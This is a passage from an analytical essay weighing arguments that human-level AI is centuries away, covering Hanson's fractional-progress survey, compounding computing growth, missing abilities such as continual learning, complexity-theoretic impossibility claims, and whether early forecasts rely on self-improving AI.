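| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | no answer | before 1993 |
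| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | speeding up | after 3990 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | slowing down | 2394 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slowing down | 2195 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | no answer | 2395 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | speeding up | 2395 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | no answer | before 1996 |
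| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | speeding up | 2196 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | speeding up | 2396 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | no answer | after 5990 |

Peter Norvig's answer doesn't fit in the table. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings, and added that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, and that search engines had become far better than people at recalling relevant facts.

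If a field covers a share *f* of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. At 5%, that is 400 years. Twenty had passed when Mitchell answered in 2012, which left 380, and by 2020, 372 were left. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* also gives 372 years as the median for Hanson's whole survey.

Using the median greatly affects the estimate, because the subfields' dates run from the 1990s to about the year 6000. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson thinks AI probably needs human ability in most subfields, which would take longer. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a critique of his forecasts, suggests that human-level AI could come sooner, because it may not need every subfield. Some subfields are groups of tasks, such as vision, which AI has to master. Others are techniques, which success with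 another technique can make obsolete, as neural networks were doing to genetic algorithms. Hanson's list contains both kinds, and his rule of judging fields by their old definitions keeps obsolete techniques in the count.

The sample is also weak. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, listed "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a group not selected by objective criteria. The fifteen acquaintances he asked could still be right, but they may not represent the field.

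### "Two to four centuries"

Hanson used the survey in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* to estimate that, at past rates, half of AI's subfields would need about two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would probably need longer. The range comes from the same calculation, since moving 10% of the way to human level in twenty years implies 200 years in total, and moving 5% implies 400.

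The book is mainly about brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models that copy a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post defending the book, Hanson calls ems human-level artificial intelligence and estimates that they will arrive within roughly a century. He is most responsible for the figure of several centuries, but his estimate of two to four centuries applies only to AI that people program or train in the usual ways.

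He also measures the distance to human-level AI in economic growth more than in years. At one doubling every fifteen years, the world economy would double twenty times in three centuries. If ems arrive after ten of those doublings and the economy then starts doubling every month, the other ten would take ten months. Ordinary AI would then reach human level after about 151 years, rather than the 300 that the extrapolation gave.

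### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016. It asked how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the gap to human level had closed in that time. It used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out those from people who thought their area had already reached human level. It then extended the rate of progress each answer implied, as with Hanson's survey.

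| Group | People | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in their subfield | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |
| Hanson's survey, 20 years or more | about 15 | 372 |

The median for everyone in the 2016 survey is about a tenth of Hanson's. Experience seems to explain part of the gap, since Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and the 2016 estimates rise steeply with experience. But only eight people in the 2016 survey had worked in their subfield that long, so two or three different answers could have moved their 142-year figure by decades.

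AI Impacts offers two explanations for why veterans gave longer estimates. One is that progress may have accelerated, so newcomers have seen only the fast years, while veterans average them with the slow years before. Suppose a field covers 0.25% of the distance a year for fifteen years and then 2% a year for five. Someone who worked in it for all twenty years has seen it cover 13.75%, which implies another 125 years. Someone who joined for the last five has seen it cover about a tenth of what then remained, which implies another 43. Both describe the progress they saw correctly. The newcomer's forecast is right if the new pace holds. If the field returns to its old pace, it needs another 345 years, and both forecasts are far too optimistic.

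In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress was accelerating. Among the people Hanson asked, nobody who commented on the pace in 2012 had noticed any acceleration, but four of the six who commented from 2014 onwards had. Kelley saw it only in the last two or three years, and Kautz and Legault in the last five.

The other explanation is inexperience. A researcher who has spent three years on a problem may not know how many promising methods have already failed on it. Hanson gave a psychological version of this in his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, arguing that people thinking abstractly tend to trust simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, someone may feel sure of a happy marriage but be unable to say whether a current relationship will survive next week. People tend to think this way when asked when AI will reach human level, whereas a veteran asked about the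 last twenty years will recall the unsolved problems.

Hanson has a point about direct questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median dates for high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour were more than 69 years apart. But a veteran who knows the obstacles still doesn't know how quickly the next method will remove them. Hanson also made his argument conditional on the problems, tools, people and incentives staying roughly the same, but since 2012 the field has changed its main method and companies have enormously increased their spending on AI.

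### The compound-growth objection

The extrapolation could be badly wrong even if the answers were perfectly accurate. Mark Xu explained why in 2021, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. Xu started with the example of a savings account.

Someone puts $1 in an account that earns 10% interest a year and wants $10 billion. After *t* years the account holds 1.1ᵗ dollars, so it takes 217 years to reach $1 billion, a tenth of the goal. A linear estimate multiplies 217 by ten and gives a total of about 2,170 years. But the account needs only 24 more years to reach $10 billion, for a total of 241, so the linear estimate is nine times too long.

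The saver would get a better estimate by counting factors of ten. The goal is ten factors of ten away, so reaching $10 is a tenth of the journey. The account reaches $10 in 24 years, so the whole journey should take about 240. Steady growth therefore looks slow or fast depending on the scale, and researchers who say "5% of the way" rarely specify which scale they mean.

Xu next considered how much computing had grown while Hanson's researchers made their 5% progress. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and the world economy, which pays for it, had been growing by about 3.5% a year. Together, these trends multiply the available computing by about 800 over twenty years. The researchers therefore made their 5% progress while their computing grew roughly 800-fold, and extending that rate for 372 years assumes that this growth continues as well.

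- The economy would grow by a factor of 1.035³⁷², or more than 10⁵.
- The computing that a given sum buys would grow by a factor of 10^(372/7.7), or about 10⁴⁸.
- Multiplied together, these make about 10⁵³ times as much computing for a single training run.

Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. The extrapolation therefore puts human-level AI at about 10⁷⁶ operations.

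The figure of 10⁷⁶ operations is absurdly large. Ordinary computers must use a minimum amount of energy for every bit they erase, and all the sunlight that has ever hit the Earth would power only about 10⁵⁵ erasures at room temperature. Undirected evolution produced human intelligence on Earth using far less than 10⁷⁶ operations. The same calculation for the 142-year estimate gives about 10⁴³ operations, which Xu considered comparable to evolution and still very high. Estimates of how much computing evolution used are rough, but they would have to be too low by a factor of about 10³³ to make the larger figure plausible.

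Xu concluded that the last few tenfold increases in computing must cover much more of the distance to human-level AI than the first few. For example, chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce people, and after more than 90% of the growth in brain size. Yet most researchers would probably say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was much less than 90% of the way to human level.

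The estimate has another problem, even if one accepts equal shares. If progress depends on computing, Hanson's answers measure how much computing the field needs, and the number of years depends on how fast people build it. During the boom, the computing used to train leading models has grown up to fivefold a year. At that rate, an 800-fold increase takes about four years instead of twenty, and the 380 years that Hanson's sum left in 2012 shrink to about 80, though nobody could keep up such growth for that long.

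### Is computing the bottleneck?

A defender of the long estimate can reply that AI is held back by missing ideas rather than a shortage of computing. Even with unlimited computers, people might not know how to build a human-level mind, and finding out might take centuries. If so, the 10⁵³ figure is irrelevant, because most of that computing would go unused.

This is a reasonable answer to the evolution comparison, but it doesn't justify the linear calculation, because ideas can compound too. One good method makes the next easier to find, and a successful field attracts more people. Anyone defending the estimate would need a reason to expect insights to arrive at the same rate for 372 years.

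Hanson is also badly placed to give this reply, because he has argued that better algorithms largely follow from better hardware. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* he points out that the two have improved at similar rates, although huge companies make hardware and small groups of specialists make most algorithms. Over fifteen years, faster processors sped up work on one production-planning problem by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000. In chess and Go programs, hardware accounted for around half of the progress. Hanson suggests that the rates are similar because researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but can test most of them only once computers are fast enough. He therefore predicted that when hardware gains slow, gains in algorithms will slow by a comparable amount.

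The evidence that hardware gains cause gains in algorithms is thin. *AGI Timelines* notes that Hanson cites only one report for this in *The Age of Em*, and that the report doesn't discuss causation. A third factor could drive both. *AGI Timelines* gives Hanson's explanation less than a 50% chance of being correct. There are also clear exceptions, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a stable range. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* groups it with methods that help at any size, rather than those that help only in large models. The technique sped up the small networks of 2016, and modern models still use it.

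If Hanson is right about hardware, he can still argue that chips will hit physical limits long before anyone has 10⁵³ times more computing, so progress will slow and the wait will be longer than 372 years. In *Researcher Returns Diminish* he does expect slower hardware gains to hold AI back. But he would then have to believe that human-level AI needs vastly more computing than evolution used, and nothing in his survey supports that. If he is wrong about hardware, the objection from computing is much weaker, and the calculation depends on the unsupported assumption that a field moves at a constant speed.

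### The subfields in 2026

Hanson's respondents named particular fields, so some of their estimates can be compared with what happened. Language is the clearest case. Language processing would have been about 32% of the way to human level by 2025 at Cardie's rate of 20% in twenty years, and about 15% at Kautz's rate.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tested language models with the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people, and took a well-educated adult as the standard. There are ten areas, each worth ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored six for reading and writing, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored ten. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks the scores down further:

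| Skill | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising letters | 0 | 100 |
| Reading | 67 | 100 |
| Writing | 100 | 100 |
| Correct usage | 33 | 100 |

A perfect score on literacy tests doesn't mean that AI has mastered language. Users still complain that much newer models misunderstand requests, and working out what somebody wants is part of understanding language. But it would be hard to argue that the field is anywhere near as far from human level as 15% or 32% suggests.

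The evidence on analogy is less direct. Mitchell's rate would have brought analogical reasoning from 5% in 2012 to about 8.5% in 2026. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 scored zero out of ten for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and GPT-5 scored seven. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best score with the standard harness rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months of 2026. Neither test measures analogy alone, but both require a model to see how a new situation resembles an old one. If the field gained only a quarter of a percentage point a year, these scores shouldn't have risen so much.

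Vision has advanced less. GPT-4 scored zero out of ten for visual processing and GPT-5 scored four, which was still well below an educated adult in 2025. That score covers much more than describing short videos. A direct comparison with the program Hanson saw in 2012 would need judges to rate a current model's sentences about the same clips for truth and importance. Even so, four out of ten is well above the roughly 8% implied by Meese's estimate for vision.

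For robotic grasping, Dollar's estimate may still hold. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical skills, and an AI's success with text is weak evidence that robots will soon grasp well. Progress of less than 1% in twenty years implies a wait of about two thousand years, although Dollar had noticed the field speeding up. Slow progress in grasping wouldn't stop an AI from doing nearly every cognitive task as well as a skilled person, but it would stop one from replacing plumbers and nurses.

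Companies have also concentrated their money on language, so other subfields have not necessarily beaten their estimates by as much. But a single large miss already weakens the case for the method. Cardie and Kautz were experts who answered carefully about their own subject, and Kautz had even noticed the acceleration, which was left out of the linear calculation.

### A goal that grows

Fractional estimates can also be too optimistic. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, describes problems that people can see in full only after they have solved part of them. Its main example is self-driving cars. Engineers had to keep a car in its lane before they could learn about windblown rubbish, emergency crews and construction sites. One driverless car drove into wet concrete. Apparently nobody had foreseen that people would stop the cars by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. Sixteen years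 after a promising robot race in 2007, cars had driven millions of miles with no one at the wheel, but the companies still hadn't finished developing them.

This makes "share of the way" an unreliable measure. Suppose researchers in a field believe they need 100 advances and make ten in twenty years. They have come 10% of the way and expect to need 180 more years. After another twenty years they have made twenty advances, but have discovered that they need 200. They are still 10% of the way there and now expect to need 360 more years, even though their pace hasn't changed. If AI turns out to need many more advances than expected, the veterans who reported 5 or 10% overestimated how far their fields had come.

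Machines also sometimes do a particular task much sooner than expected, while the broader goal stays as far off as before. Researchers once assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, and then built good chess programs that couldn't do much else. The same essay points out that GPT-4 did well on a school biology exam, apparently with shallow reasoning and a huge store of knowledge. A forecast of human-level AI has to allow for both effects, and Hanson's survey doesn't show which is larger.

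One remedy is to fix the goal in advance. *A Definition of AGI*, which describes the usual goal as a "constantly moving goalpost", tries to do this by adding up scores in ten areas to give a total out of 100. GPT-4 got 27, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, got 57. Applying Hanson's method to these scores gives about 12 points a year and puts AGI in early 2029.

That date is no more reliable than 2392. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a skill that made no progress in 29 months would never reach human level at that pace. GPT-5 is 57% of the way only if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, a single zero is enough to put GPT-5 at 0%.

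*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares ordinary averages with geometric means within individual areas. GPT-4's four reading and writing scores have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of only 2.2, because the geometric calculation replaces its zero for letters with a tiny number. Someone who assumed that language research had taken forty years to reach 2.2%, and would continue at the same rate, would have forecast nearly 1,800 more years to reach 100%. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 100 on both averages.

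## If present methods fail, does that put human-level AI centuries away?

GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories suggests a different reason human-level AI could be far off. Present methods may lack something essential that making systems bigger won't add, in which case human-level AI depends on discoveries whose timing nobody can predict.

Many researchers doubt that bigger systems will be enough. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran for its 2025 report on the future of the field, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. About 60% expected human-like reasoning to need methods that are at least half symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and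 rules. In a short online note about the survey, van der Weij counts 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

The 76% may come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose their topics. Only 31%, for example, answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body. The survey also predates the coding agents of late 2025. Its main limit is that the question was about a method, not a date. The report's own chapter on AI with a physical body (AAAI, 2025) finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines with human-level performance, and suggests that researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

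### Six missing abilities

Lists of what current systems lack vary, but six abilities come up often.

Hierarchical planning means breaking a job into smaller jobs, and those into smaller ones again. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which might include stepping over an obstacle. A good planner can change a small step without losing track of the overall goal.

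Continual learning means learning on the job. A model normally stops learning once a company releases it. Wiblin contrasts this with a new employee, who gets much better over the first few months by finding out what works, while a model levels off very quickly.

Data efficiency means learning from few examples. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, started by imitating 971,000 games between people. If a game lasts ten minutes on average, that is more than 18 years of non-stop play. AlphaStar then needed far more practice against itself.

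Generalisation means coping with things unlike the training examples. Another DeepMind system, MuZero, learned 57 Atari games but couldn't use what it had learned to play a 58th. A person who knows 57 games usually picks up the next one quickly.

Reliability means getting things right nearly every time. If a program summarises financial documents correctly 90% of the time, somebody still has to check every summary. Driving requires a far lower error rate.

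The last ability is learning from video, which is central to Yann LeCun's case against language models. Because text comes in words, a model can list the most likely next words and give each a probability, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and a single pixel means almost nothing. LeCun argues that people and animals learn how the world works mainly by watching it and acting in it, so a system that learns from text misses most of what people and animals know. He proposes systems that plan with a *world model*, which predicts events in outline (the car will stop at the red light) instead of pixel by pixel.

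LeCun also argues that models which write one word at a time tend to drift off course. Suppose each step of a task has a chance *e* of going wrong and the model can never correct a mistake. A task with *n* steps then succeeds with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a 200-step task succeeds only 13% of the time. This is a real problem for long tasks, but it shrinks quickly as the error rate falls. At 0.1%, the same task succeeds 82% of the time. Models can also catch some of their own mistakes, which this calculation doesn't allow for.

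### The gaps in 2026

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. 80,000 Hours attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, which could build whole games and applications from one short prompt, working independently for 10 or 20 hours.

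As far as the programme's host could tell, there had been "literally no progress" on the supposed obstacles, including continual learning and world models. His best explanation was that more data and computing had made the models smarter. As LeCun's formula predicts, they became more reliable as *e*, their chance of a mistake at each step, fell, until it was quicker to delegate a well-specified task than to do it.

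Agents became useful without continual learning, which many critics had expected them to need. They may still need it for some jobs. The six gaps have closed by very different amounts.

Planning has improved a lot where the goal is clear. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025, the best models did better than the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. These graders were AI systems, which may favor AI answers more than human graders would.

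Models do much worse when they have to decide what to work on. In the simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. According to 80,000 Hours, models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, whereas the test's designers think a good human player would make over $60,000. The company Andon Labs has also put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI manager found an electricity supplier and hired two baristas, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though this is weaker evidence of bad management than the egg order, because many new cafés lose money.

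Continual learning had not improved as much by July 2026. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who knew the software well might finish some of METR's tasks in a tenth of the time that newcomers take. A model that can't build up that familiarity is at a serious disadvantage in a long job, even if it works faster than any newcomer.

Companies have mostly worked around poor data efficiency by supplying more data, which is expensive. When a model practises on hard problems, it produces many failed attempts and learns little from each beyond whether the final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Wiblin cites, estimates that this kind of training may use computing a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict text. It also works best when a computer can mark the answers. There are few recordings of psychotherapy or confidential negotiations to learn from, and no program can easily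 mark either.

The evidence on generalisation is mixed. In early 2025, companies hoped that training models on mathematics and programming would make them better at everything else. Wiblin reports that the models got much better at those subjects but still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. Critics could also still ask in 2025 why language models, after reading so much, had never had a correct new idea in any science. But in May 2026 an ordinary OpenAI language model, without mathematical software, disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. 80,000 Hours describes its work as methodical rather than inspired, and all the ingredients were already in the literature. Still, the result was new, and the Riemann proof later that year was a much larger one.

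Reliability is easier to quantify. By METR's rule of thumb, when a model succeeds at half of a group of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. If METR's success curve has *b* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours reaches 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. At one doubling of the horizon every 3.6 months, reaching 99% on 16-hour tasks would take 6.6 doublings, or two years, and reaching 99.999% would take 16.6 doublings, or five years.

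Those dates are rough, because METR measures the middle of the curve much better than its ends, and success on the hardest tasks may not follow the curve. Even if each doubling took ten times as long, reaching 99.999% success would take about fifty years rather than centuries.

LeCun's complaint about video has held up better. GPT-5 was still weak at visual processing in 2025, and success at programming doesn't show that a model understands what it sees. The missing abilities are still a good reason to doubt that scaling is enough, although several have turned out to be matters of degree.

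### An attempted proof from computational complexity

Some critics think the problem is worse than a few missing abilities. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is *intractable*, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the AI must handle that nobody could supply them.

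They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would allow. If *B* is the set of possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the set that people might show in situation *s*, her program *A* needs

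Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *n* is the length of the description of a situation, and *ε*(*n*) is the margin over chance. The margin can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible. The argument then has four steps:

1. Consider a source of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable to find out which.
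2. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Run it several times on examples from this source, and test the resulting programs on new examples.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, the answers are predictable. If it doesn't, they aren't.
4. This would quickly solve the problem that Hirahara proved intractable, so Dr Ingenia can't have a fast method.

The proof also assumes that problems of this type, called NP-hard, have no fast solution. Almost all computer scientists accept that, so this assumption isn't the proof's weak point.

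Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the weak point is the second step. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof runs it on any source of examples. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on other sources. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

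Guerzhoy shows the proof's flaw by replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. The same proof would then show that no machine can learn to label these photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Some patterns are unlearnable, such as the output of a good cryptographic function, but nobody has shown that ordinary behaviour contains patterns like that. Every learning method also has an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first mastered ImageNet had one that suits natural images. A successful proof would have to show that no inductive bias makes human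 behaviour learnable. He doesn't claim that engineers will find a suitable one, but children must have one, because they learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples.

Even a sound proof wouldn't give a date. It would show how fast the required computation grows as situations get more complex, but not how much is required at any particular degree of complexity. van Rooij and colleagues infer that nobody will build a human-like mind in "the next few decades or so", but if the required computation really is astronomical, a few centuries wouldn't help much either. The conclusion would be that learning to imitate people will never produce such a mind in practice. An AI could also do an accountant's work well without behaving like an accountant, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

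### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue without qualification that human-level AI will never be built. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they began with conversation, arguing that AGI would have to master human dialogue "in its full generality" and that, for mathematical reasons, nobody can program a machine to do so. They accepted that machines could manage dialogue in very restricted settings. Chatbots now converse about almost anything, but they make mistakes, so a defender of the argument can say that they still lack full generality. It is hard to think of a test that would settle this, since any test covers a finite number of conversations.

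Landgrebe and Smith (2023) make a broader argument about complex systems in *Why machines do not understand*. They say that a computer can imitate the human mind and body only partly, just as a weather forecast only partly imitates the atmosphere. The difficulty is greatest in *non-ergodic* environments. In an ergodic process, such as repeated throws of a die, a long enough record shows how often each outcome occurs, so the past is a good guide to the future. A non-ergodic process doesn't settle into stable frequencies. Conversations and economies keep producing situations with no close precedent, and a model that learned from the past may have no relevant data for them.

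In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject two of the usual theoretical objections: that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any mathematical function, and that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, presumably including a brain (the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle). They also dismiss rising benchmark scores because of leaked answers and faulty tests, which is partly fair. But nobody could have leaked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed.

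Landgrebe and Smith's comparison with weather doesn't show that competent behaviour requires a complete imitation of a mind, as they would need it to. A forecast has to predict what one particular atmosphere will do, but an AI can say something sensible without predicting what a particular person would say next. People can't model complex systems completely either, yet they hold conversations and run businesses despite events they didn't foresee.

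If the mathematical argument is correct, human-level AI is impossible on any computer, and will still be impossible in 2400. The argument therefore contradicts the claim that human-level AI will arrive in a few centuries, rather than supporting it.

### From "unsolved" to "centuries"

The remaining possibility is that all six abilities are essential, that each needs a new idea, and that people can eventually find those ideas. To see how long that might take, suppose each problem has an even chance of being solved within 15 years, with a constant yearly chance of about 4.5%. The 15 years is only an illustration, since nobody has a good way to estimate the true figure.

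The chance that a given problem is still open after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/15). If researchers work on all six at once, the chance that they have solved them all by then is

(1 − 2^(−*t*/15))⁶.

This reaches one half after about 48 years. The last problem takes much longer than 15 years because it is the slowest of six.

Suppose instead that nobody can start on a problem until the previous one is solved. A single problem takes 21.6 years on average, more than the median of 15, because a few take very long. Six in a row take about 130 years on average, with a median of about 123. There are also cases in between, such as two chains of three problems, with researchers working on both chains at once.

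| How researchers solve the six problems | Median wait | Chance of more than 100 years | Chance of more than 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 48 years | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Two chains of three | 79 years | 30% | 1% |
| One after another | 123 years | 68% | 10% |

A wait of more than a century is likely only if the problems are solved strictly one after another, and even then a wait of two centuries is unlikely. For the median wait to be 200 years, each problem would have to take a median of 24 years if they are solved in sequence, or 63 years if they are solved in parallel.

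Researchers may also have overlooked some of the problems, as the makers of driverless cars did. If there are twelve in all, the median time to solve them rises by only about 14 years, to 62 years, if researchers work on them in parallel, but to about 250 years if they work on them one at a time. A sceptic who expects many more hidden obstacles can therefore conclude that human-level AI is centuries away only by also assuming that researchers have to solve them one at a time.

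Some of these problems may have to be solved before others. Continual learning won't help much if a system needs thousands of examples to learn anything, because a month in an office doesn't provide thousands of examples of most things. Planning in the physical world may have to wait for a good world model. The companies' recent work, as Wiblin describes it, also seems to have gone in sequence. They scaled up text prediction until the gains shrank, then training from human feedback, and then reasoning. But this took only a few years, and the companies didn't wait for a complete solution to one problem before starting on the next.

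Most of the history fits parallel work better than sequential work. Different groups have worked on vision, language, games and robots at the same time for decades. A single advance can also help with several problems. Neural networks replaced older methods in both image recognition and translation, and better training improved both planning and reliability in the coding agents of 2025. If the six problems turn out to be three, the median falls to about 34 years with the problems solved in parallel, or 58 in sequence.

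New methods can also spread quickly. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, when few people expected much from the approach. Seven years later its successors could pass most written exams. This shows that an obscure idea can become a whole industry's main approach in much less than 15 years, though not that the next method would reach human-level AI in seven, since the GPT models didn't. A new method would also use the data centres, and probably much of the software, that companies built for the old one.

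The yearly chance of a solution could fall as well as rise. 80,000 Hours expects AI to use such a large share of the world's chips by about 2030 that companies will no longer be able to expand their computing as fast by taking chips from other industries. If investors then gave up, fewer people would look for new ideas. Halving the yearly chance roughly doubles every wait in the table, to about 96 years if the problems are worked on in parallel and 245 if they are worked on in sequence. This is the strongest argument that missing abilities put human-level AI centuries away, and it requires both a long slump in research and problems that must be solved in a strict order.

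Some sceptics would reject the calculation because nobody can put a yearly chance on a discovery that nobody understands yet. They may well be right, but their objection counts against a confident forecast of "centuries" as much as against a confident forecast of AGI by 2030. If the next idea is unpredictable, it could come next year or in 2300, and the problem being unsolved today doesn't make the later date more likely.

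## Do forecasts of early AI depend on machines improving themselves?

Sceptics often say that forecasts of early human-level AI assume a machine that can improve itself, and that no such machine exists. The idea of a self-improving machine goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

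In Good's argument, people first build a machine that designs machines better than any human can, and then the intelligence explosion starts. Self-improvement explains how AI might far exceed human ability, but people have to get it to human level by other means.

### Reaching human level and going beyond it

The sceptical complaint conflates the claim that human-level AI requires self-improving machines with the claim that AI can't quickly go far beyond human level without them.

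Most people with short timelines would accept the claim about going beyond human level. In the set of beliefs that Williams describes, automated research likewise leads quickly to superintelligence. But no careful writer on either side seems to defend the claim about reaching human level. That would require some reason to think that human researchers will get stuck before they reach human-level AI, and that the unfinished AI could then solve the problems they couldn't. It would be odd for a sceptic to assume this, though it is possible, since a program could be excellent at research but very bad at other work, such as running a café.

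The term "recursive self-improvement" also causes confusion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human involvement. No such system is known to exist. OpenAI uses the term for AI speeding up the development of future AI, which has already begun. A sceptic who says self-improvement doesn't exist and a forecaster who says it does can therefore both be right, if they are using different definitions.

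A more modest version of the complaint is that the earliest dates depend on self-improvement, even if human-level AI in general doesn't. Looking at how forecasters get their dates helps test this.

### Methods that leave the loop out

The simplest method is to extend a trend. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, a trend that implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because the recent pace looked faster, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Her calculation didn't require AI to do any research. Her forecast was still too low, since GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already about a working week that autumn.

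METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* also separates the two ideas. It predicts that, if recent trends hold, AI agents will match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under ten years. It raises the further possibility that these agents could compress many years of progress into months.

Another method starts from computing power. In 2020, when Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system. She based her estimates on several comparisons, including the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood and the computing evolution did to produce people. She then projected how fast methods would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend, and worked out when somebody could afford the training. Her median was around 2050, and two years later she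 moved it to around 2040. These dates are now mostly of historical interest, but they show that a forecaster could get a date within a few decades by treating better methods as a steady trend, without assuming that a machine would speed up its own development.

Researchers who survey experts ask when human-level AI will arrive, without specifying how it will be developed. AI Impacts asked about an intelligence explosion separately from the arrival date. Some respondents probably had self-improvement in mind when they gave their dates, but a survey can't show how much it influenced them.

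### The AI Futures model

The forecasts that use self-improvement most openly come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. That scenario takes AI from fully automated coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027, with AI doing more and more of the research. The group has since built a mathematical model with three main milestones:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
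- A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually every task, and can automate all white-collar work.

Only the last of these is human-level AI in the usual sense, and it actually goes well beyond it.

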